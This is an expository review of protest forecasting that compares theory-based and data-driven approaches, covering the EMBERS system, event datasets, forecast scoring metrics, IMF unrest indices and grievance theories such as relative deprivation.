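# Theory-Based and Data-Driven Forecasting of Protest: Grievances, Trigger Events and Opinion Leaders

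## What does it mean to forecast a protest, and what do the two approaches disagree about?

Protest forecasting means predicting where and when people will protest. Forecasts usually cover civil unrest, which includes protests, strikes, occupations, riots and other public collective action directed at a government or another powerful body. Intelligence agencies pay for such forecasts, and businesses want them too. After Rodrigo Paz Pereira became president of Bolivia in 2025, his government ended fuel subsidies, the price of gasoline rose by 163%, and protesters blocked roads across the country. *From Seasonality to Semantics* (2026) reports that companies planning around the blockades had little to rely on besides intuition and newspapers. It presents a forecasting system that combines the seasonal pattern of past roadblocks with signs of escalation in six years of news coverage.

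There are two broad approaches to forecasting protests. In a data-driven forecast, forecasters choose the variables and their weights by how well they predict, and don't have to explain why they work. In a theory-based forecast, the variables or the structure come from an explanation of why people protest, such as the idea that a grievance (a group's shared sense of being wronged or deprived) builds up until some incident triggers a protest.

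### What a forecast has to state

A forecast needs an event, a place, a time window and a probability before anyone can check it. A prediction of "unrest in Venezuela" is almost certain to come true, so we learn nothing when it does. EMBERS, an automated system that a team led from Virginia Tech built for IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began emailing checkable forecasts for ten Latin American countries in November 2012. *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) explains that each alert gave a date, a city, the part of the population that would protest, the reason and a probability. *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reproduces one alert, which forecast a violent protest in Caracas on 18 February 2014 by people in the business sector over economic policy.

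That is a city-day forecast. Earlier systems typically worked by country and month, and much academic work uses the country and year. Forecasts at that scale are usually about something large, such as the nonviolent uprisings studied in *Can Structural Conditions Explain the Onset of Nonviolent Uprisings?* (Chenoweth and Ulfelder, 2015). They must be, because the ten EMBERS countries had hundreds of smaller events every month, and a forecast that Brazil will see some protest next year is worthless.

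Forecasting protest by country and year takes different information from forecasting it by city and day. Structural conditions, which are slow-changing features such as income, regime type and population, may help to distinguish one country from another, but they change too slowly to distinguish one day from the next. Daily forecasts need information that changes quickly, such as a union's strike call or a new bus fare. Daily data also provide many more cases, since 100 cities give 36,500 a year while 190 countries observed yearly give 190. A finding that a variable helps at one scale is therefore weak evidence about the other.

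### Where the records of past protests come from

Forecasters need a list of past protests to build a model and then to score it. Researchers call such lists event data. People or machines compile them from news reports, coding who did what to whom, where and when.

Trained researchers at ACLED, the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project, read sources in more than 75 languages and publish new records every week. *LEMONADE* (2025), which describes a dataset drawn from ACLED's records, reports that when ACLED's quality team rechecked 1,265 randomly chosen events, it found errors in fewer than 1% of the individual entries. For EMBERS, analysts at MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, compiled a monthly catalogue from newspapers, called the Gold Standard Report. Other hand-made catalogues include only major cases. The Carnegie Endowment's *Global Protest Tracker* covers significant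 antigovernment protests since 2017 and names a trigger for each; in September 2026 it listed more than 107 over the previous twelve months.

ICEWS and GDELT use software to code events from news reports. ICEWS, the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System, began as a project of the US defence research agency DARPA. GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language and Tone, is an order of magnitude larger, and the GDELT Project updates its live data every 15 minutes. The classic method splits a news sentence into an actor, an action and a target, then looks up the action in a coding scheme. It is cheap and covers the whole world, but it is less accurate than hand coding. Olsen, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-political Events of Conflict and Unrest*, report that political scientists prefer hand-coded data where it covers their question and otherwise use machine-coded data.

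Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2016) compared counts of Latin American protests in two machine-coded datasets, GDELT and ICEWS, with MITRE's catalogue. Each dataset correlated with the catalogue at only about 0.22 to 0.23, and with the other at 0.32, where 1 is perfect correlation and 0 is none. Only 21% of GDELT's working links led to a true protest once the researchers had removed duplicates, old news and misread sentences. Agreement improved during large surges and when the researchers counted by week or month instead of by day. The comparison is a decade old, and newer coding software has appeared since. According to Schrodt, who developed early machine-coding systems, a neural-network successor called POLECAT replaced the public ICEWS data in April 2023. Still, the comparison gives anyone forecasting protests by city and day good reason to distrust raw machine-coded counts as a record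 of actual protests.

Protest datasets would disagree even if they were coded perfectly, because they define protest differently. ACLED requires at least three people to gather in person without using violence, and it excludes strikes that involve no demonstration. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares four such codebooks and finds that they differ on strikes, riots, online protests and minimum size. CAMEO, the coding scheme behind ICEWS and GDELT, counts both strikes and riots as protests. EMBERS counted strikes as civil unrest, so a correct EMBERS warning of a strike could count as a false alarm if scored against ACLED's protest records.

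### How to tell a good forecast from a bad one

In a hypothetical example, a system monitors ten cities for 100 days, which makes 1,000 city-days, and protests occur on 50 of them. The system issues 100 warnings, of which 40 are correct and 60 are false alarms. It misses 10 protests and correctly issues no warning on the remaining 890 city-days.

Precision is the share of warnings that came true, here 40 of 100, or 40%. Recall is the share of events that the system warned of, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The two have to be read together, because a system that warned every day would have a recall of 100% but a precision of only 5%. The system was right on 93% of days overall, but one that never warned would have been right on 95%.

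Both measures depend on what counts as a match between an alert and an event. Ramakrishnan and colleagues let an alert match an event in the same country up to seven days from the predicted date, and scored the closeness of the match separately. A stricter rule lowers the precision of the same set of alerts.

AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random day with a protest above a random day without one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the example it is 0.87, counting ties (both days warned or both unwarned) as half. AUC does not depend on how rare the event is. Suppose the 50 protests were spread over 10,000 city-days in 100 cities, and the system caught the same share of protests and raised false alarms on the same share of quiet days. Its AUC would still be 0.87, but it would raise about 628 false alarms for its 40 hits, and precision would fall to 6%. Published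 models of rare uprisings can therefore have a high AUC and still be of little use to someone who must act on each warning.

The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, counting a protest as 1 and no protest as 0, so lower is better. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) gives the usual reference points of 0 for perfect forecasts and 0.25 for answering 50% every time. If the system put 40% on each day with a warning and 1% on the others, it would score 0.034. If it put 100% and 0% on the same days, it would score 0.070, which is worse than forecasting 5% for every city on every day. Ramakrishnan and colleagues report one minus the squared gap, so higher is better in their tables.

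These numbers mean little without a baseline for comparison. The natural choice is a base-rate model, which predicts only from how often events have happened recently. The EMBERS team used one based on the rate over the past three months. Suppose that 30 of the 50 protests took place in the capital, and that this was the usual pattern. A base-rate model would then warn of a protest in the capital on all 100 days and be right 30 times, without using any news.

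| Forecaster | Precision | Recall | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system, 40% on warned days and 1% on the rest | 40% | 80% | 0.87 | 0.034 |
| The same warnings at 100% and 0% | 40% | 80% | 0.87 | 0.070 |
| Base-rate model that knows each city's usual rate | 30% | 60% | 0.76 | 0.041 |
| Flat 5% everywhere, with 100 random warnings | 5% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.048 |

What the system adds is therefore ten hits, a good deal less than its 40 suggest.

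All this assumes an out-of-sample test, which scores the model on cases that were not used to build it. A flexible enough model could memorise the 50 protest dates and score perfectly on these 1,000 city-days, yet be unable to predict next month's protests. For forecasting, the sound practice is to build the model on earlier data and test it on later data. The EMBERS system faced a tougher test, because it sent out its alerts before the events and MITRE scored them.

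### Why the start of a wave is the hard part

Protests come in clusters, which makes forecasts look better than they are. If a city has one wave of protest lasting 20 days in a row, the rule "tomorrow will be like today" correctly predicts 19 of the 20 days and raises one false alarm when the wave ends, for a precision and recall of 95% each. It misses the onset, the first day of the wave, when a warning would have been most useful.

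The best figures on this gap come from armed conflict. Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, found that the risk of renewed fighting is close to 40% just after an episode ends, but only about 0.2% for countries more than ten years past their last one. Almost 90% of outbreaks came within two years of earlier fighting. A model that uses only a country's recent history will therefore perform well on average but be nearly useless for countries that have long been at peace. Protests are smaller and more frequent than wars, and organisers often announce them, so these figures do not apply to protests, but the pattern seems to. In June 2013, when a rise in bus fares set off the largest protests in Brazil's recent history, EMBERS missed the initial uptick but then forecast their growth and spread.

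### What the dispute is about

If history is a poor guide to when protests will start, understanding why people protest might be a better one. In the last paragraph of their 2014 paper, Ramakrishnan and colleagues listed "social science theory-based approaches" first in their future work. They named "modeling the rise of grievances into trigger events" and the role of opinion leaders, and asked whether there are necessary and sufficient conditions for "a festering sentiment to transform into a protest".

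Protest forecasts can model grievances, trigger events and opinion leaders. A trigger event is a particular occurrence, such as a price rise or a police killing, after which protest breaks out. An opinion leader is a person whose views or calls to action sway many others. Opinion leaders may also be organisers, the people or groups that call a protest and set its time and place. A harder question is whether any of these are necessary or sufficient conditions for protest. A necessary condition must be present for a protest to occur, and a sufficient one guarantees a protest when it is present. A forecaster who knew all the conditions of both kinds would no longer need probabilities.

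"Theory-based" and "data-driven" are the ends of a range, and most systems, including EMBERS, sit somewhere between. Theory can enter through the choice of variables. Someone on the EMBERS team thought that exchange rates and food prices might matter, and a statistical procedure then set the weight of each variable. Theory can also enter through the form of the model. One EMBERS component traced how a topic passed from a Twitter user to that user's followers and on to theirs, which assumes that people draw one another into protest. Finally, theory can shape the definition of the event. Halterman and Keith give the example of a researcher who believes that large peaceful protests make it easier for others to voice opposition. That researcher should leave violent events out of the count, and a forecast built on the count will reflect that choice.

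Another EMBERS component, near the data-driven end, started from a few words such as "protest" and "march" and drew the rest of its vocabulary from tweets. In Venezuela in 2014 it identified a shortage of toilet paper as a cause of protest. Few theorists would have listed that cause in advance, though a theory of grievances can easily explain it afterwards.

The argument for theory is strongest when there are few cases to learn from. With a handful of onsets and thousands of candidate variables, a purely statistical search will find patterns that are due to chance. Mueller and Rauh acknowledge that theory can help by narrowing down the variables and the form of the model. They instead use an algorithm that sorts millions of news articles into topics without being told what matters, and they report useful forecasts for countries with no recent violence. Scarcity alone therefore doesn't show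 that theory is the better approach. The argument against relying on theory is that grievances are hard to measure in time, that they exist in many places where nothing happens, and that the record of recent protests may already contain any predictive information they would add.

Much of the argument treats two separate claims as one: that a theory explains protest, and that using it improves forecasts. Either can be true without the other. Commodity prices are central to recent research on the causes of armed conflict, yet Mueller and Rauh's forecasts of outbreaks from the prices of 60 commodities, weighted by each country's exports, were poor. In their view, variables that researchers have identified as causes are typically not good predictors. Conversely, a Facebook page that announces a march for Saturday is an excellent predictor but doesn't explain why people are angry.

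The two claims also need different evidence. To support an explanation, a researcher might show that places with more of some grievance have more protest, other things being equal. But if the aggrieved cities are the ones that always protest, the base-rate model already predicts protest there, and the finding might not improve forecasts at all. To show that theory improves forecasts, a researcher has to run the same model on the same later cases with and without the theory's contribution, and compare the scores. In the invented example, an increase from 40 to 45 correct warnings out of 100 would count as an improvement if it held up on further data.

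## How well do mainly statistical forecasts of protest do?

EMBERS is the best-documented protest forecasting system that uses little theory, so it provides a baseline for judging whether theory improves forecasts. Its developers published the design, the scores and some of the failures, and MITRE's analysts judged its warnings independently. IARPA funded EMBERS through its Open Source Indicators program, in which "open source" means publicly available. IARPA's *Open Source Indicators (OSI)* lists three lead contractors: HRL Laboratories, Raytheon BBN Technologies and Virginia Tech. According to Virginia Tech's *Network Science*, the university's contract was worth over $22 million, and EMBERS won the program's forecasting tournament in March 2014.

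### From tweets to warnings

In early 2014 EMBERS took in about 15 GB of data a day and issued about 40 warnings. Software first worked out which places and dates each message referred to, so that "tomorrow" became a calendar date. Five models then searched the results independently:

- The planned-protest model looked for announcements of future protests, so it depended on organisers publicising their plans.
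- The volume-based model counted protest-related words in tweets, news and blogs. It added exchange rates, ICEWS and GDELT records, and the use of Tor, software that hides a person's identity online. A regression then estimated the probability of unrest in each country.
- The dynamic query expansion model, which built its vocabulary from tweets, picked out the most distinctive words in tweets that contained its starting terms, then searched again with the longer list. The list usually settled after three to five rounds, and the model then looked for clusters of matching tweets.
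- The activity-cascade model used the spread of a topic among Twitter users to forecast a protest on the same topic the next day.
- The baseline model ignored news and social media altogether. It counted how often each combination of place, reason, type of protester and day of the week had occurred in the past three months. If a combination had occurred at least twice, the model forecast it again, two weeks ahead.

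The models often produced overlapping or incomplete warnings. A fusion engine deleted duplicates and, if a warning lacked the type of protester, filled in a likely value from MITRE's catalogue of past protests. If a warning had an improbable combination of place, reason and protester, the engine could move the forecast to a more likely city nearby. Data on past protests therefore influenced even the warnings that were based on tweets.

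The engine also estimated each warning's quality from earlier successes and failures, and dropped the weakest. When it dropped more warnings, the average quality rose but it missed more protests. Muthiah and colleagues report that some government analysts preferred a long list that they could sift themselves, while others wanted a few reliable warnings about one country.

### Scoring a warning by hand

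Each warning that matched a real protest could earn up to four points, one for each of four parts:

- The date score is 1 − min(d, 7)/7, where d is the number of days between the predicted date and the actual one.
- The location score is a third of a point for the right country, another third for the right state and another for the right city.
- The event-type score is a third of a point for forecasting unrest at all, another third for the right reason and another for correctly forecasting whether it would be violent.
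- The population score is 1 for the right type of protester and 0 otherwise.

The Caracas warning was for a violent business-sector protest over economic policy on 18 February 2014. If shopkeepers had instead held a peaceful protest over economic policy on 20 February, in a city 150 km away in another state, the warning would have scored 2.71 out of 4. It would have received 0.71 (1 − 2/7) for a date two days off, 0.33 for location because only the country was right, 0.67 for event type because the reason was right but the violence was wrong, and 1 for population because it was right.

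Ramakrishnan and colleagues also used a location score that falls with distance, from 1 for the right city to 0.33 at 300 km or more. By that measure the location scores 0.66 and the total rises to 3.04. So a warning with the wrong city, the wrong day and the wrong forecast of violence can score about 3, which is close to EMBERS's average in early 2014.

The scoring also depended on which protest each warning was paired with. A pair had to meet the same-country, seven-day rule, and EMBERS had to send the warning before a newspaper reported the protest. An algorithm then chose the pairs that gave the highest total score, using each warning and protest only once. Lead time ended on the date of the newspaper report, not the date of the protest, so EMBERS could in principle earn credit for a protest that had already happened.

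These rules were lenient in countries with frequent protests. *Combining Heterogeneous Data Sources for Civil Unrest Forecasting*, by Korkmaz, Cadena and colleagues, reports that MITRE's catalogue holds 4,454 protests in Mexico over the 669 days from November 2012 to August 2014. That is nearly seven a day, so almost any warning about Mexico would have had a protest to match. Even Ecuador, which had the fewest, had about four a week. A stricter version of the rules therefore required the protest to be within 300 km of the predicted place.

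### What EMBERS scored

Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared the five models over one month. The average quality score was 2.76 for the planned-protest model, 2.88 for the volume-based model and 2.97 for query expansion. The cascade model and the baseline both scored 3.0, though the cascade model issued warnings in only two of the ten countries. The baseline, which repeats the frequent protests of the past three months, therefore did as well on average as any model that used news or Twitter data. But query expansion beat the baseline in Brazil (3.31 against 3.0) and Mexico (3.26 against 3.11), where Twitter activity was high.

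The fused system scored 3.11, only 0.11 above the baseline. Fusing the models helped more with coverage, since each model produced only a limited set of warnings. Together they reached a recall of 0.82 and a precision of 0.69, with an average lead time of almost nine days. The baseline alone was bound to miss many protests, because it skipped every combination that occurred only once in three months, and these made up about two-thirds of the combinations it counted.

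Unlike this baseline, the team's base-rate model was not limited to frequent combinations. EMBERS scored about 0.4 higher than the base-rate model under lenient matching and about 1.0 higher under the 300 km rule. The bigger gap under the 300 km rule suggests that many of the base-rate model's lenient matches were with protests far from the forecast location. In 2013 EMBERS also earned the full four points almost twice as often as the base-rate model.

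EMBERS's advantage over the base-rate model was larger when there was more unrest. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues looked only at protests that were far more numerous than in the previous three months, the gain was nearly 0.5 in months with major uprisings, such as June 2013. In ordinary months, such as November 2013, the base-rate model did about as well.

IARPA set targets for each year of the program, which rose as the years went on. Muthiah and colleagues report these results, with the target in brackets:

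| Measure | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean lead time, days | 3.89 (1) | 7.54 (3) | 9.76 (7) |
| Mean probability score | 0.72 (0.60) | 0.89 (0.70) | 0.88 (0.85) |
| Mean quality score | 2.57 (3.0) | 3.1 (3.25) | 3.4 (3.5) |
| Recall | 0.80 (0.50) | 0.65 (0.65) | 0.79 (0.80) |
| Precision | 0.59 (0.50) | 0.94 (0.65) | 0.87 (0.80) |

By month 36, EMBERS had met three of the five targets and just missed the other two, which is a good result for a live system. Lead time was the easiest target to meet, because organisers sometimes announce protests weeks ahead. Quality was the hardest, and EMBERS missed that target every year.

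The probability score, which is one minus the Brier score, is less impressive than it looks. At month 36, 87% of warnings came true. A forecaster who knew that rate in advance and gave every warning a probability of 87% would have scored 0.89, slightly better than EMBERS's 0.88. The same calculation gives 0.76 at month 12 and 0.94 at month 24, also above EMBERS's scores. EMBERS did give higher probabilities to warnings that were more likely to come true, but its probabilities added little information beyond the warnings' average reliability.

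### How much came from the recent past

The volume-based model was the most ambitious statistically, and its results show how hard it is to improve on forecasts based on recent history. Korkmaz and colleagues tested it in six countries, forecasting each day whether the general public would hold a nationwide protest the next day. They had 2,988 variables but only 669 days of data, so they used lasso, a form of regression that sets the weights of most variables to zero. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, ranged from 0.68 to 0.95. A rule that predicted the same outcome as today's also did well, though lasso had higher or steadier scores in five of the six countries.

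Two things make these scores less impressive. Korkmaz and colleagues chose the cut-off for issuing a warning by maximising F1 on the test days themselves, which a real-time forecaster could not do. Protests were also so frequent that warning every day would have worked nearly as well. In the ten-day tests, Paraguay averaged 5.64 protest days out of ten, so warning every day would have given a precision of 0.56, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.72, the same F1 as the model's. In the other five countries, the model's F1 was about 0.01 to 0.05 higher than this rule's. The gap was wider in some of the thirty-day tests, reaching 0.09 in Argentina.

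Some of the variables that lasso kept look a lot like grievances, though the statistical procedure used no theory of how grievances produce protest. It chose the exchange rate only for Brazil and Tor use only for Venezuela, where the government had strict controls on demonstrators. The word "racismo" became more frequent in Brazilian news a few days before a protest against racism in January 2014. Political scientists did contribute by compiling the dictionary of 962 words from which lasso chose. ICEWS and GDELT were surprisingly weak predictors.

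Muthiah and colleagues also tested EMBERS on protests that broke with recent patterns. They used the previous three months to estimate how many protests to expect for each combination of country, population and reason, and called a combination surprising if the actual number differed by more than five standard deviations. Their list includes protests over the minimum wage in Uruguay, the student protests in Venezuela and the Brazilian protests of June and July 2013. They compared EMBERS's recall on these events with the base-rate model's and concluded that EMBERS forecast the surges consistently.

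That is better evidence than an average over all protests, because the base-rate model cannot do well just by predicting routine events. But the test is monthly, so EMBERS could do well on Brazil in June 2013 by predicting the many protests later in the month, even though it missed the start.

The developers also tested the system with some of its sources removed. With only news, blogs and other traditional sources, quality rose by 8%, lead time by 30% and precision by 79%, but recall fell by a third. With only social media, precision rose by 35%, but quality fell by 16%, lead time by 55% and recall by 14%. Social media therefore helped mainly by catching protests that the other sources missed. Most of the advance warning came from traditional media, where organisers tended to publish their calls to protest.

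These percentages may not apply to the system at its best. Precision cannot exceed 100%, so it could rise by 79% only if the full system started below about 56%. The system's precision was 87% at month 36, which suggests that the ablation used an earlier or less selective version.

### What EMBERS missed

Muthiah and colleagues describe three large failures of EMBERS. In one, it failed to forecast the start of Brazil's June 2013 wave, whose first big protest took place in São Paulo on 6 June. Once the wave was under way, people used Twitter, Facebook and the news media to organise further protests, and the planned-protest model produced about 68% of the alerts for the period. EMBERS issued an alert for Fortaleza the day before 5,000 protesters clashed with police there. The developers count the first protests among those for which forecasters can know the cause but not the timing.

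In September 2014, Mexican police opened fire on student protesters from Ayotzinapa, and 43 students disappeared. The forecasting software EMBERS predicted the rise in protests in early October about three days ahead. For the next big day, 1 December, it forecast a nationwide protest but missed the individual cities and the size. Protesters had chosen the date because it was the second anniversary of President Enrique Peña Nieto taking office. On Twitter they wrote it as "#1Dmx", which the software didn't recognise as a date.

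In March 2015 about a million Brazilians protested to demand the removal of President Dilma Rousseff. EMBERS detected the beginning this time but not the sudden growth. Its developers had recently switched to date-reading software that did not support Portuguese, so they had translated the software's Spanish rules. The translated rules missed many dates, so the planned-protest model, which needs a date for every warning, performed much worse. The developers later fixed the problem.

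Only the 2013 failure bears much on the argument about theory. In the other two cases, organisers had announced their plans and EMBERS misinterpreted the announcements. A better understanding of why Mexicans were angry would not have helped it interpret a hashtag. In June 2013 there was little to interpret at first, so a model of public anger and the events that turn it into protest might have helped.

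### Forecasting unrest by country

EMBERS had hundreds of protests a month to learn from, but forecasts of major unrest by country have far fewer events, and recent history helps them much less. In *Measuring Social Unrest Using Media Reports*, Barrett, Appendino and colleagues (2020) built the Reported Social Unrest Index for the International Monetary Fund (IMF). This monthly index covers 130 countries from January 1985.

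The index is based on monthly counts of articles about protests, riots and other unrest in each country, taken from major newspapers and broadcasters in the United States, Britain and Canada. Each count is divided by the average number of articles on all subjects over the previous year, then scaled so that 100 is the country's long-run average. Using foreign media avoids some of the political bias of local outlets, but it probably makes small protests hard to detect in countries that get little coverage.

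A month counts as an unrest event if the index is higher than in the months before and after it, and is either in the top 2% of the country's months or at least four standard deviations above the country's average. Unrest must also account for more than a tenth of the country's usual volume of coverage. The researchers checked the articles behind each event and removed errors, such as protests in Greece over North Macedonia's name that the method had placed in North Macedonia. That left 581 events, or about one per country every eight years.

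Unrest tends to follow unrest. For about six months after an event, the monthly chance of another is roughly three percentage points higher than usual in the same country and about one point higher in neighbouring countries. Since the usual chance is only a little over 1% a month, Barrett and colleagues describe this as roughly a tripling in the same country and a doubling in neighbouring ones.

Yet this is almost no use for forecasting. Lasso used 18 months of each country's history to forecast from one to 24 months ahead. Even at the horizon that worked best, its forecasts explained only about 3% of the variation in the index. For the events, lasso nearly always discarded the history and forecast the country's average rate.

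Both results can be true because the events are so rare. If the monthly chance rises to about 5% after an event, about 95 of every 100 countries that have just had one will not have another that month. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a lottery, where holding a ticket makes winning more likely but doesn't reliably predict who will win. The index rises by an average of 174 points ahead of an event, but a rise of that size usually fades without one. Barrett and colleagues suggest that unrest has widely varied causes and that minor events, such as an increase in subway fares, can set it off.

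In *Forecasting Social Unrest*, Redl and Hlatshwayo (2021) used a machine-learning model to estimate the probability of unrest in the following year from more than 340 economic and political variables, covering 125 countries from 1996 to 2020. The model used decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether food prices rose by more than a certain amount. It forecast unrest correctly about two-thirds of the time.

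Whether that is good depends on how many false alarms there were. If unrest is as rare as in Barrett and colleagues' index, forecasting "no unrest" for every country every year would be right about 90% of the time.

Redl and Hlatshwayo also calculated Shapley values, which divide the credit for each prediction among the variables. The leading predictors were a high level of existing unrest, food price inflation and the spread of mobile phones. Existing unrest is the same kind of information that a base-rate model uses. Food prices and phones are more interesting for theory because they could reflect hardship and the ease of organising. But Shapley values only describe what the model relied on, so they don't show how much accuracy it would lose without food prices.

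### What runs now

EMBERS's daily protest alerts appear to have stopped. Virginia Tech's *EMBERS project recognized with Test of Time Award* (2025) uses the past tense for the 45 to 50 forecasts a day that EMBERS issued "at its heyday" for Latin America and the Middle East, but gives no end date. The project has since expanded to mass migration, cyberattacks and traffic incidents, and three of the original co-authors still work on event forecasting at the university.

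*A Survey on Societal Event Forecasting with Deep Learning* (Deng and Ning, 2021) lists MITRE's catalogue of protests as not openly available. Outsiders therefore cannot easily repeat the original test, or run a theory-based model on the same protests and compare the scores.

The most developed public forecasting now concerns armed conflict. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) describes HydraNet, a model on the VIEWS conflict-forecasting platform that predicts fighting involving states, fighting between other armed groups, and attacks on civilians, but not protest. Over 36 test months, HydraNet was much better than a forecast of no change at ranking places by their risk of conflict involving states, with an AUC of 0.943 against 0.70. As with the protest forecasts, though, the no-change forecast was hard to beat on probabilities, and HydraNet's Brier score was slightly worse, at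 0.012 against 0.010.

Work on protest itself continues on a smaller scale. *From Seasonality to Semantics* describes a system that covers only protest roadblocks in Bolivia. Some tests of AI forecasters now also include protest. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) has a set of 40 questions about ACLED's counts of protests, riots, battles and other events, such as whether Sri Lanka will have more protests over 30 days than its 30-day average for the past year.

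Twenty of the questions ask about any increase, and the answer to five of them was yes. The other twenty ask about a tenfold increase, and the answer was always no. Answering "no" with certainty to all 40 would give a Brier score of 0.125. Someone who knew how often the answer to each kind of question was yes, but nothing about the countries, would answer 25% to the first kind and 0% to the second and score 0.094.

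## Does measuring grievances improve forecasts?

A measure of public anger might have given EMBERS earlier warning of Brazil's protests in June 2013. Whether it would have depends on how closely protest follows from grievance and whether anyone can measure a grievance before people act on it.

### Relative deprivation and its critics

The best-known theory of grievance and unrest is in *Why Men Rebel* (1970), by the political scientist Ted Robert Gurr. Gurr argued that relative deprivation, the gap people perceive between what they believe they are entitled to and what they believe they can get, causes frustration and so makes political violence more likely. Poor people who expect little may feel no gap, while a graduate who expected an office job but drives a taxi may feel a large one.

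Gurr described three ways in which the gap between expectations and conditions can open. Conditions can worsen while expectations stay the same, as when the price of bread doubles. Expectations can rise while conditions stay the same, as when a government promises reforms and doesn't deliver them. Or expectations can keep rising after conditions have begun to decline, as when a long boom ends in a slump. The gap widens in each case, so a forecaster who followed Gurr would look at changes in the gap as well as its size.

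In the 1970s Charles Tilly and other sociologists developed a rival account, resource mobilisation theory. According to *Square Pegs in Round Holes*, a 2014 study of civil war by Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch, its main objection is that frustration is too common to explain outbreaks of violence, especially since powerful governments can easily stop protest. On this view, researchers should study challengers' money, members and organisation, because their motives explain little. In 2007 the political scientist David Laitin made a similar point about ethnic grievances. Many groups have them, and measuring them in advance does not predict well which grievances will lead to violence.

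Grievances can be essential to explaining protests yet add little precision to a forecast. Suppose that 60 of 100 countries have a serious grievance, and that major protests break out in five of those 60 and nowhere else. Warning about all 60 would catch every protest (100% recall), but only 8% of the warnings would be correct (precision), compared with 5% if the forecaster warned about every country.

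Buhaug and colleagues reply that the strength of a grievance matters, not just its presence, because strong feelings help people resist the temptation to leave the risks to others. They accept that rebels also need organisation and resources. They also distinguish grievance from inequality. Members of a poorer group have a grievance that could lead to rebellion only if they compare themselves with others, consider the difference unjust and blame the government for it. Income figures alone therefore measure only a possible source of grievance.

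### Why a link with taking part is not a forecast

Psychologists measure the sense of injustice more directly, by asking people about it. In *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (2008), Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears pooled 182 effects from such studies in three meta-analyses. Collective action correlated at about 0.35 with perceived injustice, 0.34 with the belief that the group could succeed, and 0.38 with identification with the group. The correlation with injustice was stronger when researchers asked about feelings, such as anger, than when they asked only whether people thought a situation unfair. It was also stronger when the disadvantage came from a particular event or decision than when it was long-standing.

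A correlation of 0.35 is respectable in psychology, but it accounts for only about 12% of the variation between people (0.35 squared). The studies counted support for protest and the intention to protest along with participation, and many people who say they would march stay at home. The studies also compared people, whereas a forecaster has to compare days or places. A survey might show that angry students are more likely to march than contented ones, but that doesn't tell a forecaster whether there will be a march this week.

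Protests also need only a small share of the population. In a city of a million, 5,000 marchers are 0.5% of residents, so a large march can happen when average anger is low and may not happen when it is high. *Unequal Prosperity Sparks Political Revolt*, a PoliSciData summary of an article in the *British Journal of Political Science*, reports a pattern consistent with this in 84 democracies and semi-democracies from 1977 to 2010, using data from twelve international survey projects. Nonviolent protest was more common in countries whose citizens were polarised in how dissatisfied they were, and most common where polarisation was high but average dissatisfaction was low. A model that used only the national average could therefore rate such countries as low-risk.

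### Four ways to measure a grievance

Surveys come closest to measuring grievances as the theory describes them. However, the Grantome grant summary for a University of Maryland project on grievances and instability, which the US National Science Foundation funded from 2014 to 2019, describes surveys and comparisons of countries as expensive, labour-intensive and slow. By the time researchers have interviewed people, checked the answers and published them, the period that a daily or monthly forecast covers has usually passed.

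Surveys are also least reliable in repressive countries. Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari (2022), in *When the Levee Breaks*, cite the economist Timur Kuran's 1991 argument that revolutions are unpredictable because people living under such governments hide their real opinions, so nobody knows how many others share them. People who hide their views from their neighbours will probably hide them from an interviewer too. The 84 countries in the polarisation study did not include full autocracies, where a sudden uprising may matter most.

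Inequality data avoid this problem because they don't depend on people admitting that they are angry. Buhaug and colleagues distinguish vertical inequality, which is between individuals, from horizontal inequality, which is between groups such as ethnic communities. Russia's income distribution in 2000 looked fairly equal, but some of its ethnic minorities were very poor. To capture this, they divided a country's average income by the average income of its poorest ethnic group, so a country averaging $10,000 whose poorest group averages $4,000 scores 2.5. For political grievances, they took the largest ethnic group that the state discriminated against and divided its size by the combined size of that group and the groups in power. If the excluded group has three million people and the groups in power have five million, the score is 0.375.

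The weakness of such data is their age. The income figures came from a map of economic activity in 1990, so each country had one fixed value from 1960 to 2005. Most measures of ethnic diversity use Soviet data from the 1960s. Statistics on income inequality often have long gaps, which researchers fill with estimates based on the years they have. Buhaug and colleagues argue that the ranking of rich and poor regions changes slowly, and found that India's states had grown at nearly the same rate for 30 years. This is a fair reason to use old data for comparing countries, but not for forecasting by month.

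Food and fuel prices are available much faster, since statistical offices publish them monthly and traders see some of them daily. A price rise also affects every ethnic and social group, so it can unite people who would not otherwise protest together. After Kenya's government raised fuel prices in May 2026, public transport operators staged demonstrations across the country on 18 and 19 May. ACLED's *How brutal are fuel-price protests in Kenya?* (2026) counts at least 45 events on the first day, including some in Eldoret, where President William Ruto has strong support.

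In *The Food Crises and Political Instability in North Africa and the Middle East* (2011), Marco Lagi, Karla Bertrand and Yaneer Bar-Yam compared the UN's world food price index with the dates of protests and riots. They found clusters of unrest around the price peaks of 2008 and 2011, and proposed that unrest becomes likely when the index rises above about 210. They had warned of unrest over food prices in a report to the government on 13 December 2010, four days before the uprising in Tunisia began. But two peaks are little evidence for a threshold, and a world index has the same value for every country, so it cannot indicate which government is in danger.

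National prices should do better, and food price inflation was among the leading predictors in Redl and Hlatshwayo's model for the IMF. Mueller and Rauh's poor results with commodity prices don't contradict this, because they used export-weighted prices, which are closer to what producers earn than to what shoppers pay. Even shop prices measure hardship, not whether people feel wronged. The same price increase may lead people to protest if they blame the government but not if they blame a drought.

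Social media posts and news are the fastest source of data on grievances. The Maryland project, with a budget of about $2.6 million, aimed to forecast instability by using Twitter and online news to measure, in real time, how people perceive their grievances. It planned to compare the results from the two sources with each other and with traditional databases. This comparison matters because people who post about politics are not a random sample of the population, and editors decide which complaints become news.

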